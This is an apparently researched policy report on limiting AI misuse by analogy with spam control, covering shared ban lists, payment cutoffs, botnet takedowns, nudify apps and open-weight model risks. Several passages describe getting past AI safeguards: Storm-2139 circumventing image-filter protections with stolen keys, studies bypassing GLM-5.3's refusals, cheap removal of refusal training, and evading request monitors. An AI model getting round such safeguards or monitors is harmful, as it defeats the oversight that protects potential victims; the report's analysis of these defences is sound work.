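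Providers also ban people for different reasons. *AI Giant Bans Users Who Bully Its Chatbot* (Kimmins, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic's rules now target users who repeatedly abuse Claude itself. Anthropic also closes accounts because of where the customer lives. Another provider might reasonably not care about either, but it couldn't tell these people from malware authors if the list contained only names.

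Sharing lists of banned customers could also harm competition. An agreement not to serve anyone on a list looks a lot like a boycott, and the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists boycotts among the practices that would stay illegal. The danger is greatest with distillation, where a banned customer may be the provider's competitor. Established companies could use a shared list to keep a new competitor away from every leading model.

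Sharing evidence and letting each provider decide how to act on it would meet several of these objections. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests exchanging account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, according to Just Security. Hashing alone may not hide personal data. There are only 10 billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tries a billion hashes a second can recover any of them within ten seconds. An independent operator could add a secret key to each hash and answer only whether a new customer matches an entry, so that no provider could read the others' lists.

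The operator could also require a reason and human review for each entry, delete entries after a year or two, and tell people how to appeal. If a new customer matched an entry, the provider would check their identity and set low limits while it looked at the evidence. For most fraud, the operator could wait to add an entry until a second provider had independently reached the same conclusion. Waiting would be too slow when someone appears to be making a pathogen, so providers would need to warn each other at once and have people review the warning within hours.

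## Cutting off payments and infrastructure

A banned abuser has reason to come back as long as the abuse makes money. Some spam researchers therefore studied everything a spammer needs to turn an email into a sale, which they call the spam value chain. They wanted to find a chokepoint, meaning a service that many spammers need, that few firms supply, and that is hard to replace.

### From the email to the bank

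By 2010 few spammers ran their own shops. They advertised shops run by "affiliate programmes", which supplied the website, took the payment, arranged delivery and paid the spammer a commission. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced this business from end to end.

Researchers collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, using seven outside feeds and spam programs they ran in a laboratory. Automated browsers then visited websites on the domains that accounted for 98% of those links. The researchers grouped pages with similar code and kept the ones selling drugs, replica luxury goods or software. These pages used 69,002 domains but belonged to only 45 affiliate programmes.

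The researchers also attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. Banks authorised 76 of them, 56 payments went through, and 49 orders arrived. The company that issued the cards could see which bank had collected each payment. To limit the harm, the researchers bought no prescription drugs and spent at most $277 with any one programme.

A single sale could involve many countries. On October 27 the Grum botnet sent a Viagra advertisement that linked to a domain registered in Russia nine days earlier. A machine in China directed browsers to the shop, which ran on a computer in Brazil. A computer in Turkey took the card details, a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and the parcel came from Chennai, India.

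| Resource | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | One Russian registrar had almost 40% | Under $1 in bulk, with about 900 registrars to choose from |
| Web hosting | One Romanian company had just over 10% | From $30 a month, or as little as half a cent for a hijacked computer |
| Supplier of goods | 13 suppliers, with no clear bottleneck | Probably easy to find |
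| Bank | Three banks handled over 95% | Days or weeks, plus fees and money held back |

The percentages are weighted by how much spam advertised each site, so the three banks may have had a different share of actual sales. They also depend on all of a programme's shops using the same bank, which was true of nearly every test purchase. Better evidence that banks were scarce came later, when the researchers kept placing orders for four months. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one new bank appeared.

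### Why a merchant account is hard to replace

When a customer pays a shop by card, the shop's bank asks the customer's bank for approval through a network such as Visa. If the customer disputes the payment, the shop's bank has to return the money, even if the shop has disappeared. Banks therefore check shops before accepting them, and many refuse risky ones.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more of its revenue in fees, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2%. The bank also commonly holds back 10% of the high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days. If the account is closed, the seller may never get that money, which in many cases came to more than $1 million.

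Suppose an online pharmacy takes in $10,000 a day and makes a 16% profit. After 30 days it has earned $48,000, of which the bank is still holding $30,000. If the bank closes the account and keeps that money, the pharmacy has $18,000 left to set up another account and cover its costs in the meantime. If the account lasts only ten days, the pharmacy has $6,000 left. Losing a domain does much less damage, because a spammer can buy another within minutes for a dollar.

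Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the few banks that served spammers. A handful of test purchases would be enough to update the list of banks, so defenders could act faster than sellers could open new accounts. American banks already blocked some online gambling payments this way.

### What happened when brand owners complained

Card networks and brand owners instead acted against individual sellers' accounts. A brand owner would buy a counterfeit product, and the card network would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act or face a fine. Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeits in June 2011.

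McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for about two years. They attempted 676 orders, of which 429 were authorised, and obtained data on roughly 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint about it. The table shows what happened to the researchers' next orders after a seller dropped an account.

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
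|---|---|---|
| Same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later order succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually drove sellers to a different bank, which is expensive. But the last row barely differs between the columns, so a single complaint rarely stopped a seller from taking payments altogether. For drug sellers, the share with no later successful order was 13% after a complaint and 18% without one. For software sellers, it was 38% after a complaint and 18% without one, but the 38% is based on only 16 accounts.

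Persistence seems to explain the difference. In November 2011 Microsoft began complaining about every major programme that sold pirated software, and it complained again whenever one found a new bank. About 90% of the programmes closed. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote a participant in a Russian-language forum, using the trade's name for pirated software. Complaints about drugs were less thorough, but they still hurt sellers. One advertiser wrote that Visa was "burning us with napalm", and in June 2012 GlavMed, a large pharmacy programme, stopped taking orders because it couldn't process payments.

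Sellers tried to keep investigators out. Some telephoned new customers, asked for a scan of their ID or refused cards from banks that investigators had used. One large programme began demanding a prescription. These checks also put off real customers. After one programme introduced an ID requirement, an advertiser reported that only about 10% of orders were being completed.

Other sellers made it harder for brand owners to complain. Two programmes that sold software dropped the complaining company's products but kept selling other companies' products. Pharmacies began replacing brand-name drugs with generics, although an American customer looking for Viagra may not recognise "sildenafil citrate".

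Sellers also lied to banks about what they sold. In 2010 about 90% of the drug payments were labelled correctly, but by the last two months of the study close to 70% were mislabelled, for example as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency. These accounts were easier to shut down, because a bank could close them for the false label alone. Software sellers who switched to PayPal or Bitcoin had little success.

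McCoy and colleagues measured the damage to sellers, which may not have reduced spam because advertisers could promote something else. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that payment pressure also limited services that knock websites offline for a fee. Google (2015) used a similar study of suppliers to make fake Google accounts 30–40% more expensive.

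### Shutting down the machines

Cutting off infrastructure produced faster results, but they didn't last. McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of six major botnets. On November 11, 2008, its two internet providers disconnected it after a Washington Post reporter showed them evidence of what its customers were doing. Attempted spam fell by about 60% according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*, and by 70% according to Google's *2008* (2009), a review of that year's spam.

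Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus attributes the low ones to people who counted only the spam that got past their blocklists, which already stopped most botnet mail. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) found the same pattern at a British internet provider. The provider rejected as many as 900,000 emails a day before the shutdown because they were sent to addresses that didn't exist, and about 50,000 a day afterwards. Much of the spam that disappeared had therefore been easy to block, and people with good filters would have noticed less of a change.

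The hijacked computers were still infected, so when McColo found another supplier for a few hours four days after the shutdown, its botnets started sending spam again. *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that spam began to recover within two weeks and was back to its old level after four months. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggests that spammers were building sturdier botnets or running them below capacity to avoid exposing another host. Spam recovered faster after later shutdowns. Google's *Q1'10 spam &amp; virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that recovery took less than a month after the loss of the host 3FN and two days after the loss of another, Real Host.

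Microsoft went further with Rustock, then the largest spam botnet, by persuading a federal judge to let it seize the botnet's control servers and redirect their internet addresses. On March 16, 2011, US marshals arrived at a hosting company in Kansas City with a Microsoft lawyer and two forensics experts (Krebs on Security, 2011). Spam fell by a third within two days, according to Symantec's *MessageLabs Intelligence identified that global spam volumes fell by 33.6%* (2011), but another botnet, Bagle, soon became the most active.

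eWeek's *Spam Volumes Dip Slightly as Bagle Botnet Fills Rustock Shoes* (2011) reports that spam volume for the whole of March fell by only about 2%. That is probably a misreading, since Symantec gives a 2% fall for spam's share of email, and the seizure came halfway through the month. Symantec published its figures two weeks after the seizure, too early to show how long the drop in volume lasted.

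The seizure did more lasting damage to Rustock. Microsoft worked with internet providers to clean infected computers, and Microsoft (2011) reported that the number still infected had fallen 74% by September, from 1.6 million to about 422,000. But spammers could still rent a different botnet. Payment complaints were more useful against the trade as a whole because other ways to take payment were scarcer than other botnets.

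### The weak record of the CAN-SPAM Act

The US Congress tried to change spammers' behaviour directly. The CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, allows unsolicited advertising by email if the sender is truthful, gives a postal address and lets recipients opt out. Spammers mostly ignored it. Of 1,133 spam messages from June 2004, only 14.3% had a descriptive subject line, a postal address and a working way to opt out. In a similar sample from 2006, 5.7% did.

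The FTC, which does much of the enforcement, told Congress in 2005 that prosecutions had deterred spammers and that consumers were getting less spam than in 2003. But in its own report, which Out-Law quotes, the FTC credited better anti-spam technology for the drop in spam reaching inboxes. *An Empirical Assessment of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2010) found that the act had no observable effect on the amount of spam.

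*Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015), a later analysis, was more encouraging about enforcement. It compared 5.5 million spam messages from 1998 to 2013 with monthly news reports of legal action. More trials, convictions and total days in detention were associated with less spam the following month, while fines made no difference. But more news stories about spammers being detained were associated with more spam. Kigerl suggests this is because very short detentions made the punishment look trivial.

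These are correlations, and news reports are a rough measure of enforcement, so they don't justify his confidence in longer sentences. But it makes sense that a fine wouldn't deter a spammer who can pay it out of profits or who lives abroad and never pays it.

### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai is a website where people share AI image models and pay to generate pictures. Some users made models of real people, which others used to make sexual images of those people without their consent. In April 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and made models of real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

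Civitai still lost its card payments. It told customers in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its payment processor was leaving, and the processor then left a day early. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also banned models of real people outright that week, citing payment pressure and new laws.

Users had already downloaded the models, and they put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Others went to a rival, Tensor.Art, which restricted similar content in July, also because of payment companies (404 Media, 2025). Nobody has published a count of the images people made before and after the ban, so its effect on victims is unknown. The ban probably made the models harder for casual users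 to find.

Civitai survived. It had planned to take cryptocurrency and bank transfers within a week and cards again a month later. In October it announced that a separate site, Civitai Green, would take cards and exclude sexual content, while the main site continued to allow it (Civitai, 2025). Payment pressure had changed the company's rules because the company had a lawful business to protect, but that pressure had much less influence over users who shared the files for free.

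### Apps that make fake nude images

"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photo of a person into a fake nude. Many have no other business, so they could not change their rules to satisfy a bank without closing. They charge their users, so investigators can make test purchases from them, as with the online pharmacies.

Payment companies have enforced their rules unevenly. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* found that Stripe served sites that people used to make non-consensual sexual images while it turned away lawful adult businesses. Apps can also charge users through Apple's and Google's app stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 102 nudify apps in the two stores, with 705 million downloads between them. Apple and Google removed many of the apps after hearing from the group, but both had approved them and earned commission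 on their sales.

Advertising is another possible chokepoint, because a new app needs to find users. In June 2025 Meta sued the company behind the app CrushAI, which had repeatedly got its ads past Meta's reviewers. Advertising was a sensible target, though an operator can advertise under another name.

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024. The sites had received 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of them had gone offline or blocked users in California. However, a site that blocks California can still serve the rest of the world, and the count doesn't include new sites or those under new names.

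Nobody seems to have tried against nudify apps what Microsoft did to the software sellers. That would mean buying from every significant app, complaining to its bank, and repeating both steps whenever the app found a new bank. Microsoft had a budget for this and a financial reason to persist, while a teenager whose classmates made a fake nude of her has neither. A regulator or a funded charity could do it for all victims, probably at modest cost, since McCoy and colleagues put a typical test purchase at a few tens of dollars.

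### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The group Storm-2139 collected API keys that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed online. It built software that generated AI images through those customers' accounts, which the customers paid for, and got around the safety filters. The group then sold access to the software, and users made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

Microsoft sued in December 2024 and, as with Rustock, got a court order to seize a website central to the operation. It also cancelled the stolen access it knew about. In February 2025 it named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. After the seizure, members of the operation blamed each other in online chats, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

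The case clearly disrupted this group, but its effect on the trade is much harder to judge. The group's reaction doesn't show how many stolen keys were in use afterwards, and Okta's work shows that such access was still easy to find in the summer of 2026. Seizing a website is more like shutting down McColo than closing a merchant account, because another seller can set up a new website cheaply. Naming people may have a longer effect if it leads to arrests, but three of the four people named were in places where an American company can't expect quick help from the police.

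### Which abusers have revenue to cut

Payment pressure can work only if the abuser receives payments, and the type of payment determines who can block it.

| Type of misuse | Source of money | Who might cut it off | Likely way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify apps | Small card payments | Banks, card networks, app stores | False labels, cryptocurrency |
| Resale of model access in China | Small payments from developers | Chinese payment services and shopping sites | Private sales |
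| Investment scams | Cryptocurrency from victims | Exchanges and laundering services | A rival exchange or launderer |
| Data theft with a ransom demand | One large cryptocurrency payment | The same, after the victim has paid | Waiting, or splitting up the money |
| Espionage, propaganda, terrorism | A state, a sponsor or personal savings | Often nobody | Rarely needed |

Services that customers pay by card are the most exposed to payment cutoffs. They need thousands of strangers to pay them easily every month, and an investigator can pose as one of those customers. Resellers of model access in China also need many small payments, but Western card networks have little control over how Chinese customers pay.

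A cryptocurrency scammer doesn't need a merchant account but usually has to turn the proceeds into ordinary money. Exchanges can freeze suspicious deposits, and the issuers of some cryptocurrencies can freeze coins directly. Many scammers use professional launderers to get around this. The largest known marketplace for launderers, Huione Guarantee, ran on the messaging service Telegram and closed in May 2025 after Telegram removed its channels. Much of the trade soon moved to a competitor, Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione owned a stake. This looks more like one botnet replacing another than like the collapse of the software sellers.

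Extortion is even harder to stop by cutting off payments. A group that demands $1.5 million from one company needs only one payment to succeed. Investigators can't make a test purchase, and by the time they know where the money went, the harm has already happened. Freezing the ransom could still make the next attack less attractive.

Spies, most state propagandists and terrorists don't depend on payments from victims, so cutting off payments, the method that worked best against spammers' shops, would do little to prevent the most dangerous misuse. Investigators can still seize servers or follow purchases of equipment, which may delay an operation or identify the people behind it.

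### Payment companies as censors

Two card networks handle most online card payments in the West, so pressure on them is both effective and dangerous. If both refuse a business, it may have to close without having broken any law or appeared before a judge. A company such as Visa doesn't have to hear the customers' side and has little reason to risk its reputation for a small merchant.

This has already happened to lawful work. In July 2025 the game shops Steam and Itch.io removed or hid adult games under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* contrasts these games with the Civitai models, which people had used to harm real people. Some of the games were very unpleasant, but it is hard to name anyone they injured. Itch.io hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including ones nobody had complained about.

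Defenders of payment pressure can reply that the campaign against counterfeits was much narrower. A brand owner had to buy from a particular shop and show that it sold an infringing product, and the bank had agreed in its contract not to support such sales. Waiting for a court in each country would have let sellers open new accounts faster than anyone could close them. Banks also must be free to drop customers who lie about what they sell.

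That reply is convincing for pirated software and for services that make sexual images of real people without consent. It doesn't cover lawful content that a card network merely finds embarrassing. Even for counterfeits, Levchenko and colleagues warned that the sales might be legal in the countries where the sellers' banks were located.

Card networks could limit the damage by acting only on evidence that a specific product is illegal where the customer lives. They could tell the merchant what the evidence is, give it a few days to remove the product, and let an independent reviewer hear appeals. A nudify app would clearly fail that test. A site like Civitai could keep its lawful models and its card payments by removing the illegal ones, and a game developer whose work was legal would not have to remove anything.

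## Open-weight models and abuse without a provider

When Civitai banned models of real people, its users already had copies on their own computers, and payment companies had no control over those copies. The same can happen with any open-weight model. People who run one on their own hardware don't need an account that could be closed, nobody else logs their requests, and no provider sets the price.

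*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that releasing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model. The released model retains any training it had to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often remove that easily. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of doing so for one leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

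Some abusers of open-weight models won't have to work hard to get past safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released in June 2026, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of its successor in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic, which published the study, competes with Z.ai. The US government's assessment of the older model was milder, with CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) calling its performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

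### Spammers always had the tool

Spam control never had this problem because it never depended on controlling bulk-mail programs. Those programs were always cheap or free, and charities, shops and newsletters used the same ones as spammers. Mail services such as Gmail judged messages when they arrived, largely regardless of which program had sent them.

Downloaded weights are like a mailing program, while a model API is more like a company that sends newsletters for its customers. The company can check its customers and close their accounts. A spammer it throws out can run the program on a rented machine, but still has to get past the receiving servers, now without the company's good reputation. A phishing email written with a downloaded model has to get past the same servers. The recipient's mail service can filter it by its domain or link, check its authentication and count complaints.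 For ordinary spam and much fraud, the lack of a provider therefore matters less than it first seems.

The comparison with spam understates the hardware needed to run a large open-weight model. A mailing program ran on any PC, but GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they take up 320 gigabytes. Holding them in memory with room left to run the model requires at least five graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, while a gaming card typically has 32 or less. Most people who want to run the model privately would have to rent a server, which usually leaves a record of the customer and the payment.

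This obstacle doesn't last. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trail the best models by a year or less. If that still holds, an ability new in a closed model today will reach models run on rented servers within months and those run on gaming computers in about a year.

The comparison with email is too optimistic about harms that don't pass through a receiving server. Someone who uses a model to plan the production of a pathogen sends nothing that such a server could filter. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate also sends nothing, at least until he shares it. Computer break-ins are an intermediate case, because the victim's own network receives the attack and can be defended. But each small firm has to defend itself, whereas a few large mail services protect most people's inboxes.

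### What happens to each defence

The table shows what happens to each defence when an abuser runs a model privately.

| Defence | On the private model | What remains elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | Disappears | Mail services can filter the emails it writes |
| Token prices and rate limits | Weaken | Hardware and electricity cost money |
| Identity checks | Disappear | Sender authentication; checks on people who rent hardware |
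| Reputation and bans | Disappear | Records of sending domains and addresses |
| Approved access to strong models | Disappears once an open model is as good | A head start for defenders |
| Rules for resellers | Disappear | Rules for companies that host open models |
| Sharing abuse data | Weakens | Victims and security firms can share traces of attacks |
| Pressure on payments and infrastructure | Survives | Abusers still need to get paid, and often need domains and servers |

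Releasing a model's weights most weakens plans that depend on catching a person over many requests. In Greenblatt's example, a user had only a 0.6% chance of getting 100 answers past the monitors. On a private machine there are no monitors, so the chance is 100% for any number of answers. The part of his plan that still works after the model is downloaded is leaving dangerous biology out of the training data, although someone with the right data and expertise might be able to add it back.

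Prices deter less abuse when open models are available, because these are often cheaper even when somebody else runs them. AISI tested models on simulated attacks that used up to 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being open models. At DeepSeek's rate, a million different 300-token emails would cost $3.57, less than half of what a million of Storm's pharmacy emails brought in. Writing a new email for every recipient would be profitable at that cost, which it wasn't at the prices considered earlier. The emails would probably cost more than $3.57, though, because an attack run mostly involves rereading earlier text, which is cheaper than writing new text.

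Running a large model privately can cost more than using a hosted one. Suppose a server with eight processors rents for $16 an hour and produces 7 million tokens an hour when fully busy. Each million tokens costs about $2.30, or about $46 if the abuser keeps the server only 5% busy. Small-time abusers therefore have a financial reason to use a hosted service, where somebody could notice them, but a gang that steals millions can ignore the difference.

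### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models are still ahead of the best open ones, so a provider's safeguards protect the newest capabilities from abuse for a while. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a broad index. On December 3, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

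The 93-day delay is a snapshot, because the delay grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average delay of four months between January and May 2026. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so open models may be further behind the best models that exist.

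In cybersecurity the delay appears to be longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index of hacking tests, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the best closed models had reached 171 by October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

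AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for the slightly older GLM-5.2. On short tasks, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's higher figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because Epoch AI used different tests.

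Defenders can use the time before open-weight models catch up with closed ones to fix weaknesses. According to Fasano and colleagues, organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived with similar abilities. A mail service could likewise use the strongest closed model to write scams, then train its filters on them before most scammers have a model as capable.

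But the delay helps only if it is longer than the repair takes. Suppose it takes 30 days to find a flaw, 45 to write and test a fix, and 60 to install it on most computers. The total of 135 days is less than six months but more than Raschka's 93 days. Attackers can also learn from a fix before it reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

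A head start helps much less when there is nothing to repair. Developers can fix a web browser in six months, but nobody can update people's immune systems that quickly.

### What criminals use

Open models have helped criminals, but there is no good public estimate of how often. In one prominent case, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker may not have run the model privately, however, because DeepSeek also sells hosted access.

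Providers' own reports can't show what share of abuse involves open-weight models. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study all used Claude, because those are the only accounts Anthropic can see. Hosted models would account for 80% of the total if another 208 attackers were using open models privately, but only 8% if 9,600 were, and Anthropic's data would look the same in both cases. A provider that tightened its safeguards and then saw less abuse also couldn't tell whether the abusers had given up or switched to an open model.

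Some evidence suggests that many criminals still prefer hosted models. Storm-2139 stole API keys and affiliates of ShinyHunters used Claude, although both could have downloaded an open model for free. The hosted models were better, and someone using a stolen key doesn't pay for the tokens. But these examples also come from providers' investigations, so they have the same bias.

The observed effects of open models are uncertain. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert revisits a claim he made more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, when he saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious software flaws then became public, and thieves attacked the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. By the end of October, he still largely stood by his claim but was "nervous about it". These events are weak evidence either way,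 because a rise in attacks doesn't show which models the attackers used.

Companies that investigate break-ins could provide much better evidence. They often recover the attacker's software and could record whether it contacts a hosted service or a private machine. If several of them published counts of each, using the same categories, outsiders would at least have a sample that no model provider had selected, though it would still miss attackers who left no tools behind.

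### Companies that still stand in between

Somebody usually has to supply the weights and the hardware to run them. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face can refuse to host a model, which makes it harder for casual users to find, but they can't recall existing copies. The House committee also notes that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. A site could compare files to catch exact copies, but an altered model is harder to recognise.

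Inference hosts are companies that run open models on their own computers and sell access by the token. They can take almost all the measures against abuse that OpenAI or Anthropic can, including screening requests and banning customers. Someone who uses an open model through a host is therefore not much harder to monitor than someone who uses a closed model.

Any host can offer the same open-weight model, so a scammer banned by one can get identical answers from another, whereas only Anthropic and its partners can lawfully sell Claude. A developer could use its licence to require hosts to act on abuse reports. Some Chinese developers already make large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, so such conditions are feasible. They would bind companies that risk losing their business, but GLM-5.3's permissive MIT licence has no such conditions.

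Companies that rent out graphics processors can see who pays and how much computing each customer uses, but normally not the prompts. Rules requiring these companies to identify their customers could still work, because controls outside a model can survive even when someone has retrained the model to remove its internal controls, as Ansari finds. He also cites the objection that efficient open models make such points of control partly obsolete, because people no longer need a few large cloud companies to run them.

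Identity checks would probably help more with investigations than with prevention. At $16 an hour, an eight-processor server costs $768 for a weekend, and an abuser who rents one looks like any small company trying out a model. But if the police later trace an attack to that server, a verified name would be very useful. The checks should start with the largest machines, because fewer people rent them and a gaming computer can't yet replace them.

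### Servers left open to the internet

An abuser can use a stranger's machine instead of renting one. Many people run open models with Ollama, a free program that accepts requests only from the same computer unless the owner changes the settings. It doesn't require a password, so an owner who opens it to the internet lets anyone use the model.

*Silent Brothers*, a study by the security research team SentinelLABS and the scanning firm Censys, found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that a little over 30% were in China and that nearly half had models set up to use other software tools. A stranger might be able to use those tools too, and the resulting traffic would seem to come from the machine's owner.

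Later scans produced very different totals. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on November 10. Germany, China and the United States had the most. Rapid7 scanned on a single day, while SentinelLABS combined 7.23 million observations, an average of 41 per machine, so Rapid7's lower total doesn't mean that most of the other servers had closed. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a third scan, which covered more kinds of AI software and found 36,769 exposed addresses, only 2% of them behind a login. Censys saw the number of exposed AI systems of all kinds increase by 63% in nine months, according to *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026).

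Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers it studied, or 54.8%. On 3,091 of them, somebody had left marker entries in the list of models. Some of these entries contained the server's own address, which suggests that somebody was cataloguing the servers.

Decoy servers have recorded similar behaviour. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 decoys that his fraud-detection company set up in late October. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. About three-quarters of the requests were only for things like the list of models or the software version. Only about 6% of the addresses, or roughly 680, sent requests for a model to write anything. So far, people seem to search for open servers much more than they use them.

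Model servers left open to the internet resemble the open mail relays of the 1990s, but the safer defaults and blocklists that closed the relays would do little here. Ollama's default setting is already safe, and a blocklist puts no pressure on the owner of a model server, who has no outgoing mail to be blocked. Hosting companies could still scan their own networks and warn customers, and Ollama could require a password as soon as somebody opens the program to the internet. Either step would take free, anonymous hardware away from abusers, but wouldn't stop those who have a suitable machine of their own.

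### Whether developers should release the weights

The main argument for restricting releases is that they are permanent. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 when the US government ordered it to, but a developer that learns something alarming about a published model can't withdraw it. By November 2026, Congress was also worried about who publishes the best open models. The Homeland Security Committee and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese ones. They found that the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor used them for work such as customer assistance and programming.

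The two Republican chairmen compare the trend with the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. They want to build up American alternatives, track where Chinese models are running and share more information about threats. Much of this is a sensible response to concerns about dependence on China or hidden flaws in the models. It would do less to prevent abuse, because criminals can download a model whether or not American companies such as Airbnb use it.

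Restrictions in one country would also achieve little unless they covered the leading developers. On Raschka's figures, if the United States banned American releases, the best open model would still be Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese developers had held back their models instead, the leader might have been Ergo, and the delay would have been 177 days instead of 93. Defenders would have gained 84 days, but many honest people would have lost models they use. Such a change is possible, since Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a milder bill, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

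A developer can compromise by staging a release, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI says that, to the best of their knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. These can protect Z.ai's own service, but people who download the weights don't have to use those systems.

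A two-week delay before releasing a model's weights is long enough to discover that the model is dangerous but too short to fix much of the software it can attack. Several months would be more useful, especially if defenders could use the model during that time. The developer would have to accept that a competitor might publish something similar first. It would also need to decide in advance which test results would stop the release, because otherwise the delay only postpones the harm.

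One argument for open release is that hosted models serve some people badly. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who use phones that have no signal to diagnose disease in cassava leaves. AISI says organisations can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, and without worrying that the provider will change or retire it. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

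Open-weight models also help defenders. A small hospital that can't get into an approved-access programme can use GLM-5.3 to look for flaws in its systems, without a provider's filter blocking the work as a suspected attack. Fasano and colleagues, who are very critical of the model's safeguards, accept that its abilities can help defenders. Some governments seem to have concluded that they can't keep such tools away from attackers anyway, which is how Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* interprets a call to action from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

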